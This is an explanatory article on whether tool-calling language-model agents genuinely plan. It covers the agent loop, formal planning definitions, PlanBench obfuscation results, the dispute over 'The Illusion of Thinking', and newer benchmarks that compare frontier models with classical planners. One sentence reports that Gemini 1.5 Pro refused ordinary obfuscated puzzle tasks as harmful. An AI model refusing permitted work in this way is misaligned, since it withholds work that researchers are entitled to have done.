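# Do Language-Model Agents That Call Tools in a Loop Really Plan?

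## What planning is and what a tool-calling agent does

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself, it can explain how to move a file but cannot move one. With function calling, which many developers call tool calling, the model writes a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, and surrounding software carries the operation out. Most people in the field now use "agent" to mean a system in which the software also returns the result and lets the model request another operation, repeating this until the model requests nothing more. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents of this kind.

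Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence much older than language-model agents. It studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a desired one, and its researchers have used exact definitions of "action", "plan" and "goal" for decades. Agents that call tools in a loop often look as if they plan, because they list steps, work through them and change their approach after an error. Researchers disagree about whether this is really planning, and much of the disagreement is about what the word should mean.

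### One cycle of the agent loop

For example, a company might want an agent to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. The agent has three tools: `copy` writes the database to the new server, `check` compares the copy with the original, and `delete` removes the original.

The cycle starts with the prompt, the text the model receives as input. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a plain-language description and a JSON schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's API inserts these definitions into the system message, the instructions at the head of the prompt, in a syntax the model was trained on. The model therefore receives each tool as a short passage of text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it never receives the code behind the tool, only the schema and any result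 that comes back.

This matters for planning because the schema for `delete` specifies that the tool takes, say, a server name, but not that deletion is permanent or that a copy ought to exist first. If the developer wrote those facts into the description, they are in the model's input. Otherwise the model has to rely on what it learned about databases in training.

Given the prompt, the model produces either a message for the user or a request. A request to copy the database has the three fields listed in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*: an identifier, the name of the tool and an input object with the arguments. Writing this request has no effect on any server. The surrounding program reads it, decides whether to allow it and, if so, runs the operation. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, if the program refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result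 and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The result then goes into the context, the text available to the model at its next step. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new request to the model contains the old prompt in full, followed by the model's reasoning, its call and the output of that call. Codex keeps these requests stateless, so the job's progress is stored in the growing transcript and on the servers themselves. A single turn of conversation can include hundreds of calls, and when the transcript grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. An agent that ran `check` a long time ago may then be working from a condensed version of the result.

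The last piece is the stopping rule. The program repeats the loop as long as the model's output contains a tool call, and stops when it contains none. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the spending. The program doesn't check the database before stopping, so a message with no tool call that says the database has moved ends the loop even if the move never happened.

No step in this cycle is called "planning", and the loop runs without one. Codex offers the model a tool called `update_plan`, which takes a plan and an explanation as arguments, but in the loop as Bolin describes it, no step compares later calls with the recorded plan. If the agent plans, it does so in the network's computation, in the reasoning text that many models write before a call, or in some pattern that emerges over many cycles.

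### The planning task

Planning researchers start from a description of the world that leaves nothing to background knowledge. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard version. A planning task is a tuple

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states, which does not include s₀. The remaining symbol, γ, is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and gives the state that follows. It is a partial function, meaning that for some pairs it has no value, and those are exactly the cases in which the action is not possible. Attempting such an action is a precondition violation.

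A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩. It is executable if each action is possible in the state left by the actions before it, so that sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) is defined at every step. It is valid if it is executable and the final state s_T belongs to G. A plan can therefore run without error and still end in a state outside G.

Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes PDDL's two parts. The domain file contains the types of objects, the relationships that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file contains the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a validator can check any proposed plan against these files and report the first step that fails.

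For the database, three yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a state: whether the old server still holds the original, whether the new server holds a copy, and whether a check has confirmed that the copy matches the original. The answers are yes, no, no at the start, and the goal is to make them no, yes, yes. The tools behave as follows.

- `copy` is possible while the original exists. It puts a fresh copy on the new server, which by definition nobody has checked yet.
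- `check` is possible only while both the original and the copy exist, since it compares them.
- `delete` is possible while the original exists. Whether there is a copy makes no difference.

Three facts have eight possible combinations, and the tools can reach six of them. There are also six orders for running each tool once, and only one is a valid plan.

| Order | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
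| copy, check, delete | Every step is possible; a checked copy remains on the new server and the old server is empty | Valid plan |
| check, copy, delete | The first step has no copy to compare | Invalid: precondition violation at step one |
| copy, delete, check | The deletion works; the check then has no original to compare | Invalid: one copy survives, of unknown quality |
| delete, copy, check | The deletion works; nothing remains to copy | Invalid: the data are gone |

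The two remaining orders fail in the same ways, one by checking too early and the other by deleting first. The shorter plan, copy then delete, is executable but not valid.

Two of the six reachable states are dead ends, meaning that no sequence of actions leads from them to the goal. In one there is no data anywhere, and in the other there is an unchecked copy but no original. Running `check` too early does no harm, and an agent in an ordinary loop would read the resulting error, run `copy` and carry on. But if the agent runs `delete` too early, the call reports success, and the agent learns of the mistake only when its next call, `copy`, fails and the damage can't be undone. How far an agent can get by trial and error therefore depends on whether its mistakes can be reversed, which is a property of the environment more than of the model.

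In the formal version, γ is a function, so every action has one outcome, known in advance. A planner that relies on this assumption has no reason to check a copy, so the task above makes the check part of the goal. Real copying jobs, however, sometimes stop halfway. The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, which accompany a recent textbook on planning, say that most real environments break the classical assumptions, and that the resulting prediction errors are acceptable if they are rare and have no severe consequences. Deleting the original after a truncated copy is rare enough, but it is about as severe as a database error can be.

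### Planning before acting and planning while acting

An offline planner receives a task description and must return either a complete plan or a declaration that no plan exists. It may do any amount of internal work first, including many calls to a language model, but it gets no further information from the environment. Asking a model in a chat window for the steps of a database migration is offline planning in this sense, however long the model reasons.

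An online agent chooses actions while it acts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define it as a policy, a rule that takes the history of the interaction and gives the next call, and that may involve chance. They write the history as hₜ = ⟨o₀, x₁, o₁, …, xₜ, oₜ⟩, where o₀ is the instruction, each x is a call and each later o is the result of that call. In much of the literature, a policy takes the current state as its input, but an agent with tools cannot see the state directly, so it uses the history instead. The transcript that Codex sends back to the model at every cycle is approximately hₜ.

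A call is either a sensing call, which returns an observation without changing the state, or a state-changing call. Philosophers and logicians call the first kind epistemic and the second ontic. In the online version of the database job, `check` becomes a sensing call. It changes neither database and reports either a match or a mismatch. The planning task had to record the check as an artificial fact about the world, but now the result is in the history, where the policy can use it. A good policy is to copy if there is no copy, check any unchecked copy, copy again after a mismatch, and delete only after a match. This policy handles a truncated copy, which no fixed sequence of three steps can do.

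The same distinction appears in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four labels that a tool's provider can use to indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed environment. A tool without labels is assumed to change things, possibly destructively. Anthropic uses the read-only label to decide which calls may run at the same time, and runs state-changing calls one after another. Because a provider can mislabel a tool, the standard treats the labels as hints that should be distrusted unless the source is trustworthy. Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a tool is being called at the right time. `delete` has the same "destructive" label before and after the check, but calling it before the check can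 be disastrous. Labels can trigger a confirmation prompt, but the agent still has to work out the order of its calls.

Under certain conditions, an online agent can do at least as well as an offline planner, even though it must commit to each step before knowing the next. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that a fixed series of c sensing calls reveals the whole task. The agent can make those calls, run any offline planner internally on what it has read, execute the resulting plan π and submit, which takes c + |π| + 1 calls. In their test environment c is four, so a job with a three-step plan would need eight calls. Under these conditions, if an agent does worse online than the same model does offline, the cause lies in the agent: what it chose to look at, how the software presented the task, or when it committed itself. The proof assumes that actions have the same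 effect when executed as they do in the plan. If copies can fail silently, the online agent may do strictly better, provided it checks the results.

Experimenters partly decide what counts as a failure. In that test environment, an impossible state-changing call ends the episode at once, because such an action might be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a deployed system. A request with a misspelt tool name only returns an error. Most commercial agent loops would return an error in both cases and let the agent continue. The authors acknowledge that a more lenient rule would favour online agents.

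Planning researchers were arguing about how planning relates to acting well before language models became part of the debate. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2013) complained that their field had produced many planners and very few actors, and that it underestimated how much deliberation acting requires. Tool-calling agents act readily, but how much they deliberate is an open question. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues argue that an agent working out which tools to call, and in what order, is doing some planning and not only executing. In their travel example, the agent has to query the available flights before it can decide which one to book, so it cannot finish planning before it starts acting. They nonetheless advise against trusting such agents with long tasks and would have a conventional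 planner decide which agent runs when.

### Three tests of genuine planning

People who ask whether an agent "really" plans tend to mean one of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

The behaviour test checks whether a system produces valid plans for new tasks. The tasks must be new because a model could repeat a familiar plan from memory, such as the sequence of copying, verifying and then deleting that many online migration guides recommend. Experimenters therefore generate fresh tasks, give objects random names, or replace every meaningful word while keeping the structure, a technique called obfuscation. If `copy`, `check` and `delete` became three nonsense words with the same rules, the valid order would stay the same, but the guides would help only if the model recognised the underlying structure.

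The process test asks whether the system compares possible futures before it acts. An agent passes if, before calling any tool, it works out that deleting first would lose the data and copying first would not, and chooses on that basis. Success alone doesn't show this. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that an agent may also reach its goal by an inefficient route, from memory or by luck. The agent's stated reasoning is limited evidence too, because the text a model writes need not match the computation that produced its choice. Oota and colleagues instead measure whether the actions follow the declared plan in order, which is a weaker property because an agent can follow a plan exactly without having compared it with any alternative.

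The guarantee test comes from computer science. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, has both properties on the database task. If the search started from the state in which the data are gone, it would correctly report that no plan exists. These guarantees hold relative to the description of the task, so if the PDDL file omits the fact that copies can be incomplete, a sound planner will return a plan that fails on a real server.

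A system can pass one test and fail another. In Blocksworld, the field's standard puzzle, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A ten-line program can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This program passes the behaviour test on any number of new puzzles and is sound and complete for that one domain, but it never compares two possible futures. The same is true of the database policy above once somebody has turned it into a script, because only the person who wrote the script looked ahead.

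Breadth-first search is the opposite case. It clearly passes the process test, and it also passes the guarantee test. But on a task with hundreds of objects it runs out of memory before returning a plan, so in practice it fails the behaviour test where planning is difficult. A language model might write a careful comparison of deleting first and copying first, get one consequence wrong and lose the data. Another might solve every task anyone has tried on it, with no guarantee that it will solve the next one.

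The guarantee test is the most exact of the three but probably the worst guide to what "planning" ordinarily means. People plan house moves and military campaigns without any proof that they will find a plan whenever one exists. The test is mainly useful for deciding which systems to trust with irreversible actions. The process test comes closest to what most people mean by planning, but it is by far the hardest to apply because it concerns events inside a network. Most experiments use the behaviour test instead.

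### The main positions

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is the best-known sceptic. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) divides planning into knowing about actions, their effects and common recipes, and making sure that the steps do not interfere with one another. He thinks language models have absorbed an enormous amount of the knowledge but cannot check for interference between steps. In the database example, "put the data on the new server" and "clear the old server" each have an obvious recipe, but combining them carelessly destroys the data. He calls what models do approximate retrieval of plans. One of his arguments is that a model takes the same time on each token whether the problem is trivial or undecidable, so the problem's difficulty cannot determine how much work the model does. This argument is weaker for models that write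 long reasoning before they answer, since they can use more tokens on a harder problem, although the time for each token has not changed.

Kambhampati argued that describing tool-calling agents as planning confuses acting with planning. Models can obviously call outside services, he granted, but people have usually designed the sequence of services beforehand. He proposed that models suggest candidate plans and that separate, reliable programs check them. He was speaking in April 2024, about the models of that time.

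Corrêa and colleagues hold that frontier models have since overturned the sceptical conclusion. They apply a strict form of the behaviour test, with newly generated tasks, obfuscated versions and a validator that rejects any plan with a fault. They accept any valid plan, even if it isn't the shortest, and acknowledge that the models remain neither sound nor complete. They gave the models no tools, so their claim concerns offline planning and leaves open what the same models do when they make one decision at a time in a loop.

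Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues are concerned with that gap, and mainly with what counts as evidence of planning. They argue that crediting an agent with planning requires a record of its actions in which a formal model of the task has validated each step. The agent's success rate, its own explanations and another model's verdict are not enough. Most benchmarks would count an agent as successful if it deleted the database first and later restored it from a backup it happened to find. If the goal required an unbroken chain of checked copies, the validated record would show the failure at the second call.

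These views conflict less than they seem to. The claim that models do approximate retrieval is about process, while the claim that they perform competitively on new tasks is about behaviour, and both sides would have to meet the demand for validated traces. The sceptical view still has implications for behaviour, because models that only retrieve should do badly when familiar names are removed and when the steps of a plan interfere with each other. Both conditions are easy to create when a validator is available.

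## Writing a complete plan before acting

Researchers have measured offline planning more exactly than any other part of this dispute, because the model's whole answer is a list of actions that a program can check. Results have also changed most here. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of puzzles with at most five blocks. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving more tasks from competition domains than the planners that had won the competition.

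### How a model receives a task and a program checks the plan

In PDDL, the `copy` tool from the database example might look like this:

```
(:action copy
  :precondition (original-on-old)
  :effect (and (copy-on-new) (not (copy-checked))))
```

The precondition lists the facts that must hold before the action. The effect lists the facts that the action makes true and, after `not`, the facts it makes false. A planner can compute the transition function γ from three such entries alone.

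Corrêa and colleagues put the domain file and the task file into the prompt, followed by worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, such as using an action that isn't in the domain file. The model may reason at length, but it gets one attempt and must return its plan between two markers. A script then passes the plan to VAL, a validator that the International Planning Competition has used to check its entrants' plans.

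VAL checks a plan by simulating it. It starts with the initial facts and stops if any fact required by the first action's precondition is missing. Otherwise it adds and removes facts according to the action's effect and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the resulting facts satisfy the goal. VAL rejects a plan that fails any of these checks, even if the plan looks sensible or is nearly right. Given the plan copy, delete, check, it would accept the first two steps and reject the third.

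Earlier experimenters mostly wrote the tasks in English. They used a template to turn each fact and action into a sentence, and a matching program to turn the model's answer back into formal actions for VAL. The format mattered a good deal at the time. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 puzzles in English and 106 of the same puzzles in PDDL.

### PlanBench and the fall under obfuscation

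Those 600 puzzles come from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the benchmark that shaped the early debate. It contains about 26,250 prompts that cover eight abilities, from producing a plan to predicting the result of one. Most later work used only the Blocksworld plan-generation tasks, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. The group, which includes Kambhampati, chose Blocksworld partly because people find it easy. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave 50 people one puzzle each, and 39 produced a valid plan.

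Language models did far worse. GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600, and GPT-4 solved 206 when the prompt included one worked example. Asking GPT-4 to write down the state after each action raised its total only to 214. After further training on 1,000 solved puzzles, GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 test puzzles.

Low scores don't show how a model gets its correct answers, so the group used obfuscation. Drew McDermott had introduced this method to the planning competition in 1998 to check that planners worked from the rules rather than built-in knowledge of a domain. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names with ordinary but misleading words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings. The table shows one plan in all three vocabularies, for a puzzle in which one block sits on another and the goal is to swap them.

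| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack B from C | feast B from C | wio5amhq7814n006 B C |
| 2 | put down B | succumb B | kip9uw781pv62umn B |
| 3 | pick up C | attack C | u64y1a9apusmslxb C |
| 4 | stack C on B | overcome C from B | j4gv801gnu2it0yj C B |

A classical planner does the same work on all three versions of the puzzle, because only the names differ. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 ordinary puzzles, one Mystery puzzle and none with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that a system deriving its plans from the stated rules should be robust to a change of names. They concluded that GPT-4's successes came from pattern matching, with familiar words such as "stack" and "block" leading it to familiar sequences of actions.

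This result was the experimental evidence for the retrieval explanation. Kambhampati had also argued for it on general grounds, writing in Communications of the ACM that nothing in how language models are trained or used suggests that they can do principled reasoning. The group later added a dictionary to the prompt, explaining that "attack" means picking up a block and so on. This should have helped a model that could reason but found the strange words confusing, but GPT-4's score rose only to 10%.

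Kambhampati attributes the models' weakness to interference between the steps of a plan, but a test by Valmeekam and colleagues fits that explanation less neatly. They regraded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under more forgiving rules, in which every action is always possible and no action undoes an earlier one, which means steps can't interfere. About 39% of the plans still failed to reach the goal, so GPT-4 was often leaving out necessary steps as well as putting them in a bad order.

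A lower score under obfuscation can also have several causes. Misleading words carry associations that a solver has to suppress, and long random strings are harder to keep apart and copy correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the Mystery tasks as harmful, presumably because of the vocabulary of attack and pain. The human volunteers worked only on ordinary Blocksworld, so nobody knows how far their 78% would have dropped with goals worded like "object C craves object B". High scores under obfuscation are easier to interpret, since familiar names can't have produced them, but there were none until late 2024.

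### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had run it on PlanBench for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). They called o1 a large reasoning model (LRM) to distinguish it from its predecessors.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
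|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

*Tasks solved out of 600, with no worked example in the prompt.*

Llama 3.1 scored highest of the older models on ordinary puzzles but near zero on the Mystery version, which makes it the clearest example of the retrieval pattern. The pattern is weaker in o1-preview. It lost almost half its score when the words became misleading, and more when they were random strings, but it still solved 224 tasks with no meaningful names, too many for the wording to explain. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports a similar gap in another domain, with 94% of 200 ordinary tasks solved and 52% of the obfuscated ones.

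The sceptics had called older models approximate retrievers, but they now wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as an approximate reasoner. Their criticism now focused on larger puzzles, unsolvable tasks and cost. On 110 puzzles with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly those needing fewer than 28 steps. It also wrote plans for many tasks that had no solution. It cost $42.12 per hundred tasks, against $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 puzzles on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

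These are good reasons not to use o1-preview as a planner, but weaker reasons to deny that it plans, since people fail at long plans too. The number of reasoning tokens also levelled off as the puzzles grew, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it. If so, some of the failures on larger puzzles came from the cap and might disappear in a later release.

### When the benchmark is part of the failure

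The best-known dispute about reasoning models concerned the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. For each model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

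One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the main models in the study, could write at most about 64,000 tokens. If each move takes around ten tokens, the list for 12 disks (4,095 moves) fits within that limit and the list for 13 disks (8,191 moves) does not. The prompt also required models to include the complete list whenever they tried out a solution in their reasoning, which uses up the limit sooner. So above some number of disks, even a model that knew the algorithm perfectly would have scored zero.

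River Crossing had a more basic fault. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can be solved for at most five actor-agent pairs. The original experiments used the same boat for six or more pairs, so they counted models as failing on puzzles that had no solution.

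*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) raised both objections within days and spread widely. Its first author is an AI model, Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Alex Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) made a related but more serious argument. It accepted that the measured collapse was real but argued that features of the experiment had confounded the conclusion.

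In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles above five pairs. They defended the rest, and their defence on output limits is good. The collapse began at seven or eight disks, where the answer has only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before a model could have run out of space. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a Hanoi test in which the models failed even though no answer was cut off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks.

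It is less clear what those failures reveal about reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of an error-free solution is then 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is just as accurate on each move of a large puzzle as on each move of a small one. The first error would come at around move 100 on average, with wide variation, regardless of the number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found it puzzling that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would produce such reversals quite often.

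In a test of a similar idea, DeepSeek-R1 ran without randomness in its word choice, and its performance still collapsed. That rules out unlucky word choices but not slips in general, since a model with no randomness can still make a mistake every hundred moves. A constant error rate can't fully explain the results either. At one mistake per hundred moves, a model would solve about 73% of 31-move puzzles perfectly, but Claude solved nearly all of them. A constant rate also wouldn't explain why models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew. Still, a sharp drop in perfect answers is poor evidence that a model has lost track of the puzzle.

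River Crossing was the more instructive puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues stressed that their models failed even with three pairs, where 11 crossings suffice and neither objection applies. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble at that size. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable solutions: a larger boat allows a simple shuttle that the solver can repeat indefinitely, while in the harder cases the solver has to find one of very few sequences that work. The number of pairs, which the original study used to measure difficulty, hardly mattered.

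### Three hundred and sixty new competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues published the first version of their study in November 2025 and extended it to newer models in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, using the competition's settings for size. For comparison, they ran three classical planners: LAMA, a standard choice in earlier studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each of which had won a track of the competition. Each planner had one processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task.

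Among the classical planners, LAMA solved 204 tasks, DecStar 227 and Scorpion Maidu 234. Among the language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205. Progress had been abrupt, since GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. When random strings replaced every name in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 245 to 231, GPT-5's from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1's from 20 to zero.

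| Domain | What the plan must do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
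| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers collecting data | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners, then tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 21 more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and 15 more in Spanner. Without those two domains, it would have solved fewer tasks overall, 156 to 181. It solved about half as many tasks as the planner in Rovers, and also solved fewer in Miconic, Sokoban and the standard Transport tasks.

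Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, the plan is easy to write once the pattern is clear, because the agent picks up spanners on the way to the gate and then uses them one after another. Sokoban has no such repeating pattern. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there, and whether a push is safe may depend on what has to happen many moves later. This contrast is similar to the one between roomy and tight boats in River Crossing, and it suggests that current models are better at finding and carrying out a repeating procedure than at searching among plans that mostly fail.

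Miconic is a partial exception. Its tasks have a simple solution, since the lift can carry passengers one at a time, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nine tasks that all three planners solved. These tasks can have hundreds of passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro most likely failed because the plans were so long that it made a mistake or ran out of tokens. It did reach its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens in some of the obfuscated tasks.

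Even so, the models can now write very long plans without a mistake. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. If a model made a mistake on one step in every hundred, its chance of writing that plan correctly would be about one in 35 million. The comparison with the Hanoi results is loose, because lift journeys are easier to keep track of than disks on pegs. But it's hard to see how a model could write such a plan without closely following the state of the task for most of it.

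The language models need far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on one processor core and often finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, and it solved fewer tasks than any of the planners. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude. The comparison therefore shows what each system could do under its usual conditions. The planners might have solved more tasks if they had been given a tiny fraction of DeepSeek-R1's hardware.

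### How much the scores support

The study's results counter the complaint that models succeed only on toy puzzles. PlanBench problems have at most five blocks, while the new Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 11 of the 45 tasks, possibly including the largest. But moving a block takes two actions, so a plan of several hundred steps moves a hundred blocks or more, far more than in the puzzles o1-preview had failed to solve.

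The lead over Scorpion Maidu deserves less weight. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so chance could have affected the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more Transport tasks when the names were random (34 against 30), and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 to 41 in Spanner. Meaningless names shouldn't make planning easier, so differences of this size are probably ordinary variation between runs. An overall lead of 11 tasks doesn't establish that the model is the better planner, and a different choice of eight domains might have changed the result. It still seems safe to say that the model is in the same class as Scorpion Maidu, and newer models have come out since.

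Any valid plan counted, however wasteful. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and classical planners are still clearly better at it. The difference is trivial in the database example, but it would matter to a delivery company, because a valid plan could involve twice the necessary driving.

The systems also fail in different ways, which the scores don't show. When Scorpion Maidu can't solve a task, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid. VAL caught such plans in the experiment, but it needs a formal description of the task, which somebody moving a real database is unlikely to have written. A high score on whole plans also doesn't guarantee the simpler abilities that planning seems to require. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel et al. (2026) found that most models scored below 65% on narrower questions, such as which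 actions are possible in a given state.

Obfuscation was meant to show whether a model relies on what it has read about a domain. Because Google makes Gemini's reasoning text available, Corrêa and colleagues could check it for signs that the model had identified the domain. Although every name was a random string, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from the structure of their rules. It never identified the other four, which were Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner.

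In the four domains the model identified, obfuscation removed the names but not the model's knowledge of the puzzle. Once it has worked out that the strings describe Sokoban, it can use everything it has read about Sokoban. If that knowledge kept the scores up, they should have fallen much more in the other four domains. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in those it did not. With so few domains and so much variation, this comparison is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that recognizing the puzzles kept the scores up.

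### What remains of the retrieval explanation

The original explanation was that familiar names lead a model to familiar plans. This still fits GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 well, but it can't explain how a model solves 231 new tasks with random names, many of which need plans that nobody has written down before. GPT-5's score fell by a quarter without familiar names, so they still help, but they are no longer necessary for success.

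A model might instead recall a known method. Although the tasks in the study are new, planning researchers have published strategies for most of the domains. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning often follows the same textbook strategy as the ten-line program, unstacking everything before it builds the goal. A model that recalls this strategy and applies it correctly to a hundred blocks passes the behaviour test, but that doesn't show that it weighed alternatives. People plan this way too. An experienced database administrator, for example, doesn't search through possible orders of copying and deleting.

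Kambhampati's current position is broader. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he described reasoning models as also doing approximate retrieval, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed a huge number of worked solutions and learned what their steps look like. Its reasoning text adds material to the context that makes a correct continuation more likely, but doesn't record a derivation. His group found in 2025 that a model could do as well on a formal reasoning task after the experimenters replaced its correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones.

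He was speaking about reasoning models, not replying to Corrêa and colleagues, but his account suggests an answer to their results. He uses the term "inference horizon" for the number of steps a model can follow by relying on its training. The Apple puzzles showed the limit for 2025 models. Newer models can follow more steps, though the gains are uneven and in most cases the models haven't learned the underlying algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple conclusions were simply wrong. He said they resulted from a quirk in how developers had trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

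The horizon describes the data so far reasonably well. It fits the Hanoi failures and the larger Blocksworld puzzles that o1-preview could not solve. Its weakness as an explanation is that almost any improvement can count as a longer horizon. A system that had learned the general algorithm but made occasional slips would also do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, and better training would also extend its range. The two could be told apart by where the mistakes occur, since slips should be scattered through a plan, while a model working from absorbed examples should go wrong mainly where a task stops resembling them.

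The length of a model's reasoning is another clue, since it bears on Kambhampati's older argument, which rests on models spending constant time on each token. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on Blocksworld-type tasks lengthens in proportion to the number of logical steps, and that its performance stays high under obfuscation. The paper treats this as a sign that the model works through the task's structure step by step, since looking up an answer should not take longer with each additional step. It also concedes that internal representations might provide some shortcut, which only access to the network could settle. A defender of retrieval could reply that imitating a longer worked solution also takes more tokens.

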